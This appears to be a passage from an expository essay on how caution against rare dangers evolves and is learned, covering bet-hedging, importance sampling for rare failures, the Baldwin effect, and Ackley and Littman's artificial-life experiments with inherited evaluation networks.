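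If small floods instead hit a random tenth of the river in every generation, each low nester faces the same risk as before, but its relatives elsewhere are safe. The low nesters then leave 0.91 daughters each per generation, so 1,000 of them shrink only to 389 over ten generations, and they outcompete the high nesters.

The average that predicts growth over many generations is the *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of n generations' fitnesses. For low nesters with one big flood, it is 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79, below the high nesters' 0.85. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, give an approximation that shows where the difference comes from:

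G ≈ μ − ρσ² / 2μ

Here μ is the ordinary mean, σ² is the variance in fitness among individuals, and ρ is the correlation between the fitnesses of two carriers of the same gene in the same year. If deaths are independent and the population is large, ρ is close to zero and only the mean matters. If all carriers do well or badly together, ρ is 1. The approximation is meant for small fluctuations, so the value it gives for the big flood, 0.87, is too high.

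Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate the importance of ρ with a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or in separate nests, where each nest has an even chance of flooding. If nests flood independently, both kinds of mother raise one chick on average, and in a large population the failures and successes balance out. Under their condition for finite populations, the benefit of spreading the eggs in a population of 1,000 is about 0.05% of a mother's offspring. A small loss of offspring from the extra work of building a second nest would cancel that benefit.

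Ratcliff, Hawthorne and Libby (2014), in *Courting disaster*, found a similar pattern in organisms that hedge by varying among themselves. Rapid diversification was most useful when a single disaster hit a large part of the population, especially if the population was small and disasters were frequent. Caution can vary among relatives in the same way. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* models stress that usually follows a warning but sometimes comes without one. Populations evolved in which some genetically identical individuals entered a protective state without a warning. This was usually a disadvantage to those individuals, but it could carry their genotype through a disaster that came without warning.

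Even a disaster that strikes everyone can come too seldom. King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, calculated when a finite population will evolve to switch at random between strategies as a precaution against a rare environment. For evolution to favour switching by a ratio of at least R, two conditions have to hold approximately:

sN > log(R) and θN > √R

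N is the population size, s is the advantage of switching when the rare environment comes, and θ is the rate at which it comes. For a ratio of 10 in a population of 1,000, the rare environment has to come at least once in about 300 generations. A deadlier environment raises s but doesn't help meet the second condition. Long gaps are worse when the aversion itself reduces reproduction. If an aversion reduces offspring by 1% and 99% of a population has it, selection will reduce that share to 1% in about 900 generations without a disaster.

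If the flood destroyed every low nest, it would multiply the low nesters' numbers by zero, and no run of good years could make up for that. The outcome would then depend on whether any birds already nested high, perhaps because of a chance mutation or to avoid foxes. If some did, the whole next generation would descend from them, and the flood would have spread high nesting more than thousands of separate deaths would. If none did, the population would die out. Such a catastrophe can therefore spread an existing aversion, but it gives a population without one no time to evolve it. In an artificial search, a programmer can get round this limit by starting a new population when one dies out.

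### Making rare dangers common

Engineers also struggle to learn about dangers that rarely occur. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, where safety-critical events occur in a tiny part of a huge space of situations. One remedy is to make these events more common in simulation and then correct the results for their increased frequency, a method called *importance sampling*.

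In the search with 480 genomes, a programmer could raise the hazard's frequency from one lifetime in 1,000 to one in ten. A generation of careless genomes would then suffer 192 deaths instead of about two. The programmer would correct for the change by counting each death as 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 deaths, and each lifetime without the hazard as slightly more than one lifetime. The expected total of weighted deaths is still 1.92, but its typical error falls from about 72% to 7%. *FIRE* (2022) applies this correction within Q-learning, for a system that decides where to run computing tasks when servers occasionally fail. It raises the failure rate during training and multiplies each update by the true probability divided by the raised one.

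The correction doesn't change how much caution helps or harms fitness. An aversion that lowers fitness by 1% would be a net benefit if the hazard really killed one learner in ten, and a search without the correction would keep it. With the correction, the search still rejects it, but with more confidence. A designer who wants the extra caution has to make the fitness measure count a death as worse than the loss of one lifetime.

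Another remedy is to look for failures on purpose. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand but still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, more than the humanoid's entire training. They instead trained a network to predict falls from the starting position, using data from earlier in training, when the humanoid fell more often. By testing the positions with the highest predicted risk, they typically found a fall within 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. For a simulated racing car, the search was 198 times faster.

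They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. By the end of random testing, 36 had never fallen, so they could not be ranked, just as the careless genomes above cannot be told from the careful ones. Guided testing with importance weights picked a version over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The method depends on the weaker versions failing in ways related to how the final one fails, so it could miss a type of fall that appeared only late in training.

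Guided sampling can improve a learner as well as test it. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) started with a simulated four-legged robot that failed 3.58 times in 10,000 trials, or about once in 2,800. Further training on randomly chosen terrain lowered the rate to 3.57 at best. They then trained a model to predict failures, chose more of the terrain it rated risky, and reweighted the data. The rate fell to 2.48 after three rounds and eventually to 1.47. Much of the later gain came from adjusting when a specialist controller took over from the original one, so better sampling does not account for all of the improvement.

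The choice of difficult situations matters too. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a study of simulated driving, reports a crash rate of 18.65% after training on replayed traffic, 15.95% after training against ordinary adversarial traffic, and 11.80% when the training concentrated on situations from which the driver could still learn. Selection has a similar limitation, because a hazard that no inherited behaviour could avoid kills careful and careless animals alike.

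Engineers can also learn from accidents that almost happened. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites a large study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes, and argues that including the near-crashes makes risk estimates more precise. Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that training on both near misses and crashes improved the safety of self-driving software by up to 90%. An engineer can mark a near miss as a partial failure, but it contributes to natural selection only if it affects the animal's survival or reproduction. A forager that nearly falls but recovers unhurt leaves as many descendants as one that never went near the edge.

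With enough prior information, importance sampling can estimate the probability of events far rarer than any in these examples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models produce specified outputs, some with a probability of one in a billion. They altered a copy of the model so that it produced the output more often, then reweighted the results. For the events they could check most reliably, with probabilities below one in ten million, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the computation used to alter the model.

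All these methods require someone to specify the danger first. Yang et al. need a test that recognises the event and a signal that guides the search towards it. Uesato et al. defined a fall by the height of the humanoid's head. He et al. drew terrain from a grid of 10,000 possibilities and note that reweighting cannot recover a scenario that was never sampled. If a programmer builds a plateau with cliffs but no hollows full of odourless gas, the gas has a probability of zero in the simulation, and multiplying that probability by any number leaves it at zero.

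## How learned avoidance can become innate

Learning can also aid selection for inherited caution, through the Baldwin effect. James Mark Baldwin, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn independently proposed the idea in 1896.

Suppose that one kind of berry on the plateau makes foragers sick. No forager is born disliking it, but some learn to avoid it after a few bad meals and others never learn. In the first step of the Baldwin effect, the learners stay healthier and leave more descendants, so the ability to learn to avoid the berry spreads. Every learner is still sick for several days while learning, so a forager born with a slight dislike of the berry's smell needs fewer bad meals and does better still. In the second step, selection therefore favours foragers that need less learning. After enough generations, the young may refuse the berry the first time they smell it.

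The Baldwin effect resembles Lamarckian inheritance, except that a parent's bad meals don't change the genes its offspring inherit. The inborn dislike arises through mutation or a new combination of genes, and learning affects only how many descendants its carriers leave. Turney adds in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that Lamarckian inheritance would require working backwards from a learned habit to the genes that would produce it, which is generally intractable.

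*Genetic assimilation*, a term from the embryologist Conrad Waddington, is the process by which a trait that once needed an outside trigger comes to develop without it. Prosser (2022), in *The Interaction Between Lifetime Learning and Evolution*, recounts Waddington's best-known experiment. Heat made some fly larvae grow into adults whose wings lacked certain veins, and Waddington bred from those adults. Within fourteen generations, flies with such wings appeared without heat. This is only indirect evidence that learned avoidance can become innate, because wing veins are not learned and Waddington chose which flies bred. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, saw no clear empirical evidence for the Baldwin effect itself, so the case for it rests largely on simulations.

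### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built the first computer model of the effect. Each individual has a small neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. A gene can be right, wrong or learnable, and a learnable gene leaves its connection to a switch that the individual can set during its life. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) complete settings is useful, and a network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none. Selection therefore can't favor partial progress, so evolution without learning can find the useful setting only by chance.

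The population has 1,000 members. At the start, each gene has a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being learnable. An individual gets up to 1,000 trials, and in each one it sets all its switches at random. If it hits on the good setting, it stops. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the fitness as

F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

where i is the number of trials used. An individual born with the good setting scores 20, one that finds it on trial 500 scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1. Higher scorers are more likely to become parents. Each child takes some genes from one parent and the rest from the other, and a learnable gene passes to the child still learnable, whatever the parent discovered.

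In 50 generations, a population without learning produces 50,000 genomes, which can cover less than 5% of the possible settings. Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

Learning allows an individual to succeed without having every gene right at the start. But an individual with even one wrong gene can never succeed, because no trial changes that gene. The chance that a starting genome has no wrong gene is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so about three of the first 1,000 individuals can learn the answer. They typically have 13 learnable genes, and a random trial has a 1 in 8,192 chance of setting 13 switches correctly. Averaged over all starting genomes without a wrong gene, the chance of success within 1,000 trials is about 18%. The first generation may well contain no success, but once an individual succeeds, its genes spread quickly, and its descendants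 with more right genes succeed sooner. The average score is about 8 with ten learnable genes and the rest right, about 15 with eight, and above 19 with five.

After 50 generations, about 55% of genes were right and nearly all the rest were still learnable. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little pressure to make the last few connections innate, because a few switches take only a few trials to set. An individual with one learnable gene needs two trials on average and scores 19.96 instead of 20. This 0.2% difference is not far above 0.1%, the level below which luck outweighs selection in a population of 1,000.

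Weak selection can only be part of the explanation. An average individual still had nine learnable genes, and replacing one of them with a right gene would have raised its expected score from 11.6 to 15.2. The population had also lost variation. Once every member has the learnable form of a gene, selection can't spread the right form because no member carries it, and the original simulation had no mutation to bring it back. When Fontanari and Santos (2017) repeated the simulation in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, one gene had reached this state by generation 91.

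Fontanari and Santos argue that the original run showed only that selection favours learning. To see whether the answer could become fully innate, they simulated a very large number of populations until the members of each were genetically identical. The complete set of right genes took over in about 17% of the populations, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about one population in ten million.

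The size of that gap depends on the starting mix of genes. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that without learning, mating would break up the good setting even if an individual found it. Santos and colleagues calculated that such an individual would leave, on average, slightly more than one child with the good setting. When half the genes were right at the start, the good setting took over in 14 of 100 populations without learning.

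Learning doesn't reduce the number of possible settings, either. A generation of 1,000 individuals with 1,000 trials each can make a million trials, about as many as there are settings, so much of the search happens through learning trials instead of births. Hinton and Nowlan consider this an advantage because a trial takes far less time and energy than producing a new organism.

### When a failed trial can kill

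The bargain depends on failures being cheap. As an illustration, suppose we change one assumption, so that each failed trial kills the individual with probability 0.01 before it can reproduce. Its chance of surviving 500 failures is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For a genome with no wrong genes, the chance of finding the good setting within 1,000 trials becomes:

| Learnable genes | Harmless trials | Each failure 1% fatal |
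|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | 62% | 9% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 76% |
| 1 | almost 100% | 99% |

Learning almost stops working for genomes like those in the first generation, though it can still work for genomes that are already mostly right. The average chance of success for starting genomes without a wrong gene falls from 18% to 2.5%. The 997 or so individuals with a wrong gene keep trying, and almost all of them die. In nearly nine out of ten populations, the first generation would leave no survivors.

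Lethal trials also raise the advantage of a fully innate answer over one with a single learnable gene, from 0.2% to about 1.2%, because even one failure now carries a risk of death. Danger therefore strengthens selection for making a learned habit innate, but it also kills the learners who would have started that process.

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, a failed trial gives no clue about which switches were wrong. If it came with a warning that identified them, an individual without wrong genes would need at most two trials, and its risk of death would be at most 1%, however many learnable genes it had.

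On the plateau, a forager might slip off a knee-high ledge and bruise itself, or feel the ground crumble and scramble back. It can survive these minor accidents and near misses and learn from them to avoid drops. Foragers that learn this after fewer mishaps would leave more descendants, and the wariness could become innate.

The forager also has to register the bruise or the fright as bad. Hinton and Nowlan note in a footnote that their individuals must be able to recognise the good setting, and that this ability "must precede the Baldwin effect". In an animal, pain and fear can provide this ability, and they are part of the primary reward. Learning therefore can't supply the original evaluation, but an outer search can produce one if individuals inherit the network that evaluates.

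If a danger gives no survivable warning, learning cannot guide selection towards avoiding it. Selection can still favour avoidance directly, and can do so gradually, because each small increase in caution, such as staying one step further from a cliff edge, slightly lowers the risk. Hinton and Nowlan accept that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would struggle to find a path without learning. The effect is neither available nor needed for a simple aversion to an unsurvivable danger. It is more plausible for survivable dangers that demand a complicated response, such as recognising a predator's approach and choosing the right escape route.

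### When learning slows selection

Even when a danger is survivable, learning can hinder the evolution of an innate aversion. If foragers born without a dislike of the bad berry learn to avoid it almost immediately, they leave nearly as many descendants as those born with the dislike. Learning then hides the genetic difference from selection, which the computer scientist Giles Mayley called the *hiding effect*.

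Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, give a way to predict whether learning will speed up or slow down evolution. They divide an individual's fitness with learning by its fitness without learning. Learning speeds up evolution if this ratio is higher for individuals with better innate behaviour, and slows it down if the ratio is lower for them. Their proof covers populations in which better innate behaviour always means higher fitness.

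In Hinton and Nowlan's model the ratio rises. Without learning, genomes with eight and nine learnable genes are both useless, but with it their average scores are 15.2 and 11.6. The ratio falls in a model by Daniel Papaj, in which insects have to adapt to a single available host plant. An insect's innate response x lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and after t learning trials its response is

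z = 1 − (1 − x)e^(−Lt)

Here L is the speed of learning. Fitness is 1 − (1 − z̄)², where z̄ is the average response over the insect's life. Without learning, two insects with innate responses of 0.2 and 0.6 have fitnesses of 0.36 and 0.84, so the second is 133% fitter. With L = 0.06 and 100 trials, their fitnesses are 0.982 and 0.996, so the second is only 1.4% fitter.

The same model can show both effects at different times. In simulations by Lauren Ancel, which Prosser reviews, a flexible population got near the best behaviour sooner than an inflexible one but then converged on it more slowly. *Influence of learning on range expansion and adaptation to novel habitats* describes a similar trade-off. Learning gave a simulated species time to adapt by letting it survive in a new habitat that its genes were poorly suited to, but it also reduced the fitness differences that adaptation depended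 on.

Selection favours innate avoidance more strongly when learning has greater disadvantages. Turney lists several, including the energy and time learning takes and the animal's vulnerability while it is still learning, and suggests that an animal may do better to avoid snakes, for example, by instinct than by trial and error. In *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, even a small penalty for learning was enough to push learned behaviours towards becoming innate. Fontanari and Santos found that the good setting was most likely to become fully innate when individuals had about 250 trials, not 1,000, because learning becomes too easy with more trials and rarely succeeds with far fewer. Selection wouldn't keep the number at 250, however, because individuals allowed more trials tended to do better than others in the same population.

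Learning from one's own mistakes can't produce the hiding effect when the danger is fatal, because careless individuals die before they learn caution. But help from others could. If parents always pulled their young back from the edge until they had learned to stay away, foragers born careless would survive about as often as those born careful, and selection for innate caution would weaken.

Learning also persists where the things worth avoiding keep changing. If a different berry becomes poisonous every few generations, an inborn dislike of the old one is useless or harmful, so selection preserves the ability to learn. A steep drop is dangerous in every generation, so changing conditions are a weaker reason for avoidance of drops to remain learned.

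### Evolved starting points in deep learning

Hinton and Nowlan's individuals learned by guessing. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to deep learning, using individuals that learned by *gradient descent*, which adjusts a neural network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. An evolutionary search altered the networks' starting weights and, in some experiments, settings such as how fast they learned. Each new network began from the inherited starting weights, without the changes its parent had made through learning.

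In one experiment, a network had to reproduce a wave from ten sample points after only five learning steps. The height and position of the wave differed from one life to the next, so no fixed output could fit every life. The evolved network already produced a wave at birth, and learning then adjusted that wave to match the target.

In another experiment, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards in some episodes and backwards in others. Fernando and colleagues compared the Baldwinian search with a search without learning and with a Lamarckian one, in which learned weights carried over between episodes and passed to the offspring. The Baldwinian search did best, and the Lamarckian search did worst because its cheetahs got stuck running backwards whatever the task. The exact ranking is tentative because it rests on only five evolutionary runs. When the task was instead to run at a target speed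 that rose slightly from one episode to the next, the Lamarckian search did best, because the weights learned for one speed were a good starting point for the next.

Evolution preserved learning in the Baldwinian cheetahs, giving them high learning rates and starting weights that biased what they learned. Fernando and colleagues conclude that a bias in learning, rather than a fixed behaviour, became innate. This bias is close to what biologists call preparedness. The experiments don't test whether this works when mistakes are fatal. A cheetah that ran the wrong way lost reward, but the episode continued and it could still learn.

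Recent work has found other problems on which it helps to judge candidates after learning but pass on only what they were born with. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) uses simple local improvement as the learning. One task was to find the largest possible set of points in a network with no links between them. On one group of large networks, the Baldwinian search found sets of 42 points on average, compared with 38 for the Lamarckian search and 31 for evolution without learning. On a second task, the Baldwinian and Lamarckian searches nearly tied. Benito and colleagues also analysed an artificial problem made of blocks in which partial progress points the wrong way. They proved that longer blocks make the other two searches much slower but do not change how the Baldwinian search's running time grows with the size of the problem.

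Combining evolution with learning is not enough to demonstrate the Baldwin effect. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) evolves one layer of a network and lets another learn, but cautions that because the designer chose this split, it is not evidence that learned behaviour has become innate. In *Personality Requires Struggle*, Resendez Prado (2026) evolved chess-playing agents that also learned during each game. That paper does not claim a full demonstration either, since one would require tracking genetic assimilation over hundreds of generations and its experiments ran for at most 100.

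Faster learning can also evolve without any improvement in behaviour at birth. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) trained each network, scored it after training, and passed its untrained weights on to its offspring with small random changes. After 4,000 generations on a task of matching items to their attributes, networks needed 148 rounds of training instead of 1,597, but their performance before training never improved. In a pole-balancing task, untrained evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than networks that had never evolved.

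This search scored only the networks' behaviour after training, so it did not select for better first attempts. An outer search can favour caution at birth only if it also counts deaths during learning.

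## Artificial life experiments with inherited evaluation networks

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world in which deaths during learning do count. Their paper, *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, belongs to artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulated populations. Its agents live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls, and carnivores that hunt them. According to Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, an agent reproduces once it has stored enough energy, either by copying its genome with occasional mutations or by combining it with a neighbour's. An agent's fitness is the number of descendants it leaves, rather than a score calculated by a formula, so an agent that a carnivore catches while it is still learning leaves few or none.

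Each agent has two neural networks. The *action network* turns what the agent senses into a move north, south, east or west. It starts with inherited weights, which change as the agent learns. The *evaluation network* turns the same information into a single number for how good the situation is. Its weights are also inherited but stay fixed for life. A danger prior can therefore evolve in the reward, through the evaluation network, or in the starting behaviour, through the action network. According to Mitchell, Ackley and Littman wanted to see whether evolution could produce agents that behaved well and correctly judged situations to be beneficial or dangerous.

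The original paper gives few of the settings needed to repeat the experiment. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world with open code and published every setting they chose. Their grid is 100 by 100 squares, and an agent sees up to four squares in each of four directions. Six inputs per direction give the nearness of the closest empty square, wall, plant, tree, carnivore and fellow agent. Its health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant bring the total to 28 inputs. Connecting these to one evaluation output and two action outputs takes 84 weights, the same number that Mitchell gives for the original. Mitchell adds that each weight takes up four bits of the genome, which makes 336 bits in total. About a third of them encode how the agent evaluates its situation, and the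 rest encode how it behaves at birth.

### One learning step

At each time step, the agent evaluates its situation and subtracts the evaluation it made one step earlier:

r = E(t) − E(t−1)

If r is positive, the last move seems to have improved matters, and the agent becomes more likely to make that move again in similar circumstances. If r is negative, the agent becomes less likely to. Only then does the agent choose its next move, using the revised action network. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo write the revision as

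Δθ = α · sign(r) · ∇ ln π(a | x)

where θ stands for the weights of the action network, a is the move, x is what the agent sensed when it chose that move, and α is the learning rate, which they set at 0.05. The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the move more likely. The agent also rehearses. After a success it repeats the revision up to 20 times, stopping early if the network produces the successful move again, and after a failure it does the same until the network produces a different move. A single experience can therefore change its behaviour considerably.

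Suppose an agent has an evaluation weight of −0.6 for a carnivore to the east. The nearness input is 1 for an adjacent carnivore and falls linearly to 0.5 at four squares, the limit of the agent's sight. The agent steps east, and a carnivore comes into view four squares away. The evaluation falls by 0.3, which discourages a step that the agent took when it could see no carnivore. If it steps east again, the evaluation falls by another 0.1, and this time the agent usefully learns not to step towards a carnivore it can see. If it instead steps west and the carnivore disappears from view, the evaluation rises by 0.3 and the agent learns to retreat.

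In this example, the agent learns to avoid carnivores from an inherited dislike of seeing them, before any carnivore has touched it. Avoidance is harder to learn because carnivores also move. In the 2026 version they see six squares, so they can start chasing an agent that can't yet see them. If the agent retreats one square and the carnivore follows by one, the evaluation doesn't change, so the agent learns nothing from retreating, even though it was the right move.

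An agent in the 2026 version can also learn from injuries. Its health starts at no more than 1, and each carnivore attack or collision with a wall reduces it by 0.1. An agent in full health can therefore survive nine attacks and dies on the tenth. If its evaluation network gives health a positive weight, each attack it survives lowers the evaluation, so an older agent could avoid carnivores because of past injuries as well as an inherited dislike of the sight of them.

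### Why the signals cancel around a loop

If we add up the signals over n steps, every evaluation except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[E(1) − E(0)] + [E(2) − E(1)] + … + [E(n) − E(n−1)] = E(n) − E(0)

An agent that walks in a circle and ends with the same inputs has E(n) = E(0), so the signals add up to zero. It can't gain by repeatedly approaching a plant and backing away, unlike the simulated cyclist, which could gain by riding in circles. The signal has the form of potential-based shaping with γ equal to 1, but there is no other reward for it to supplement. In the 2026 version, though, each move uses 0.3 of a maximum of 100 units of energy, so an agent that values energy finishes a loop slightly worse off.

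Signals that add up to zero can still change behaviour, because each one applies to a different move. Suppose the evaluation network gives a weight of +0.5 to being in a tree, where carnivores can't see the agent. Climbing in then produces a signal of +0.5, staying produces zero, and climbing out produces −0.5. The total is zero, but the agent learns to climb in and not to climb out. An agent that values shelter too highly could come to stay in trees when it needs to feed.

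The rule of Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also discards the size of each signal. If the evaluation rises in three small steps and falls back in one large one, the amounts cancel, but the agent gets three encouragements and one discouragement. The agent therefore learns no faster from a strong aversion than from a weak one. An aversion's strength matters only when a move changes several things at once, such as a step that brings both a plant and a carnivore closer, because it then determines whether the evaluation rises or falls.

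Unlike Q-learning, this rule doesn't pass information back from later events to earlier choices. An agent can't learn that a path leads to trouble five steps later unless the evaluation already drops at the first step. The inherited evaluation therefore has to reflect later consequences, which a Q-learner's reward doesn't have to do.

### Five kinds of population

Ackley and Littman compared agents that both learned and evolved with agents that only evolved, agents that only learned, agents that kept random weights for life, and agents that ignored their senses and moved at random. They measured how long each population lasted before extinction. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, report that populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest on average, with learning alone close behind and evolution alone far behind.

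Learning does so well without evolution, even though selection has not shaped the evaluations that guide it, partly because it has more information to work with. Nolfi and Floreano (1999) point out in *Learning and Evolution* that evolution has only a single value for each individual, such as its number of offspring, while a learner receives information through its senses all its life.

A useful evaluation is also more likely to arise by chance than a useful set of moves. To evaluate plants correctly, a random network needs positive weights on four inputs, one for each direction a plant might be in. The chance of this is 1 in 16. To walk towards plants from birth, an agent needs the right sign on eight weights, because each of the four inputs has to set two outputs correctly, and the chance falls to 1 in 256. These odds count only the signs of the weights and assume that nothing else is in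 view. Among a few hundred random agents, perhaps a couple of dozen would have an evaluation from which they could learn to feed, but only about one would walk towards plants from birth.

For a stationary hazard such as a cliff, however, this advantage disappears. The agent only has to avoid one of its four moves, so a random action network has a three in four chance of responding safely to a drop in a given direction and a 32% chance of responding safely in all four. A random evaluation network has only a 1 in 16 chance of rating drops as bad in all four. The success of learning alone is therefore better evidence about finding food, or fleeing a pursuer in the right direction, than about avoiding an edge.

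Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found a similar advantage for learning in another evolving population. Individual learning kept poorly adapted agents alive where evolution alone led to extinction, but it also hid their poor adaptation from selection, another case of the hiding effect.

### What happened to the inherited evaluations

Ackley and Littman let one well-adapted population run far beyond the limit they had set for the comparison. It lasted for millions of steps but eventually died out.

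If a run lasts long enough, researchers can infer which genes selection is preserving from how much each gene varies. Agents with a mutated copy of a gene that matters leave fewer descendants, so the gene stays much the same across the population until it no longer matters and mutations accumulate. Mitchell and Forrest describe how Ackley and Littman applied this reasoning to food. In early generations, the genes that made agents evaluate being near food as good stayed fairly constant, while those for the starting weights of the action network varied. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman concluded that early agents needed the evaluation to learn to approach food, but that their descendants were born approaching it and no longer needed the evaluation. They saw this as a version of the Baldwin effect. Mitchell and Forrest caution that the strength of the effect remained unknown.

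An evaluation that selection no longer maintains can become harmful as well as useless. Suppose a particular weight changes sign in one birth in 1,000. After 1,000 generations without selection, the chance that a lineage has the original sign is only about 57%. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo use Ackley and Littman's term *shielding* for when good inborn behaviour protects a badly adapted evaluation from selection.

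The same could happen with a danger. Foragers could be born with a tendency to step back from drops, even though their evaluation of drops has drifted until they like the sight of one. Each time such a forager steps back, its evaluation falls, which makes it slightly less likely to step back the next time, so it gradually learns to be reckless. If this takes longer than most foragers live, selection against the faulty evaluation is weak. If lives become longer or learning becomes faster, more foragers die because of it.

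It's hard to judge from a single extinction whether something like this helped to end Ackley and Littman's long-lived population. The change that Mitchell and Forrest report is in how agents evaluated food, and it doesn't show that agents inherited, kept or lost a dislike of carnivores.

### The experiment repeated with 4,000 trials

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original comparison had no confidence intervals or statistical tests. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population, using the same set of starting conditions for each. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps, a cap they set because their hardware was limited.

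| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

The three populations that learned, evolved or did both ranked in the same order as in the original. Adding evolution to learning lengthened survival by 61 steps, or 6%. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 81 steps, so the gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

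A small gain is to be expected in such a short trial. An agent with full energy can make 333 moves before it starves, and the trial lasts only about six times as long, which leaves time for few generations of selection. Ackley and Littman reported shielding and the Baldwin effect from runs at least 1,500 times longer.

The cap also shrinks the differences between populations, because one that would have lasted a million steps is counted as lasting 2,000. If every population still alive at the cap had gone on for another 100,000 steps, for example, the averages would have been about 13,000 steps with learning and evolution and 9,700 with learning alone, a gain of 35% instead of 6%. Nobody knows how long the survivors would have lasted, so the trials measure how well populations get through a dangerous start but not how well evolution does afterwards.

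The poor result for evolution alone is harder to explain. These populations died out on average 27 steps sooner than agents walking at random and 69 steps sooner than agents with fixed random weights, and both gaps are too large to be due to chance. Too little time for selection would explain why evolution didn't help, but not why these populations did worse than both of the other groups.

One possible reason is that breeding uses energy. A plant fills an agent's energy store to its maximum of 100 units, and producing one offspring takes 50, so a parent has half as many moves left to find its next meal. Mitchell describes the original populations with learning alone as having no reproduction. If the 2026 populations with fixed weights didn't reproduce either, their agents kept that energy. Another possible reason is that evolution reduces variety. A trial lasts as long as its last survivor,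 so having many different agents helps in case one is unusually good. Evolution fills the population with near-copies of whichever agents bred first, and over so few generations those may just have been the ones that started next to a plant.

Under either explanation, the result would depend on settings such as the energy needed to produce an offspring or the rate at which plants grow. Ackley and Littman published few of their settings, so nobody can tell how close the new world is to the old one. The new trials are good evidence that learning helps in a world with these settings, but weak evidence that evolution alone is generally worse than moving at random.

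The benefit of evolution also varied with the kind of learner. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo built a second type of agent, which replaces each neural network with a list of two adjustable if-then rules. These agents survived for 1,277 steps on average with learning and evolution, 1,149 with learning alone and 1,013 with evolution alone. Adding evolution to learning extended their survival by 128 steps, twice the gain for neural agents. The rule-based agents with learning alone also outlasted the neural agents with both learning and evolution.

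These figures don't isolate the effect of the inherited evaluation network. Evolution changed both the evaluation network and the starting action network, so the 61 steps could come from either. Agents can also die of hunger or injuries, and survival times don't distinguish the two. A direct test of inherited aversion would give newborns from a late generation a random action network, so that they inherited only their evaluation network. If they learned to retreat from carnivores after fewer attacks than the founders did, or before any attack, the evaluation network would contain the aversion.

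### Networks that teach themselves

Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi used the inherited part of the network differently. Their agents have *teaching units*, whose outputs serve as targets for the rest of the network. If the agent's output for "turn left" is 0.2 and the teaching unit's is 0.9, the agent adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. The two parts evolved together, and the agents that survived were those well equipped to learn.

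This arrangement has an advantage over an evaluation network for avoiding danger. Ackley and Littman's agents have to make a move before they can find out whether it improved their situation, and the move may be fatal. A teaching unit supplies the correct response directly, so a forager could learn to step back from a drop without first stepping towards it, provided the teaching took effect before its first bad step.

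Learning can be useful even when the genes already encode the right answer, because the surroundings may change. In a later experiment by Nolfi and Parisi, a robot had to find a target that it could not see, and its surroundings alternated between light and dark from one generation to the next. A fixed response that suited one generation could fail in the next, while a robot that taught itself could adjust to whichever surroundings it was born into. Because the task was to reach a target, the experiment is evidence for inherited guidance in searching, not for inherited avoidance of danger.

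A robot experiment by Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, reviewed by Nolfi and Floreano, comes closer to avoidance. The small wheeled robot began each life with random connection strengths, and its genes specified only how each connection should change with experience. Selection favoured robots that moved fast and kept away from walls. The best ones took fewer than ten cycles of sensing and acting to learn to move forward without getting stuck. One of them always began by reversing until it found an object, then turned until the object was on its right. These robots inherited a way of quickly learning to avoid obstacles and some fixed opening moves, but no evaluation of their experience. Nolfi and Floreano list irrevocable damage during learning among the general disadvantages of learning, but these robots ran little risk of it because the obstacles were harmless enough to learn beside.

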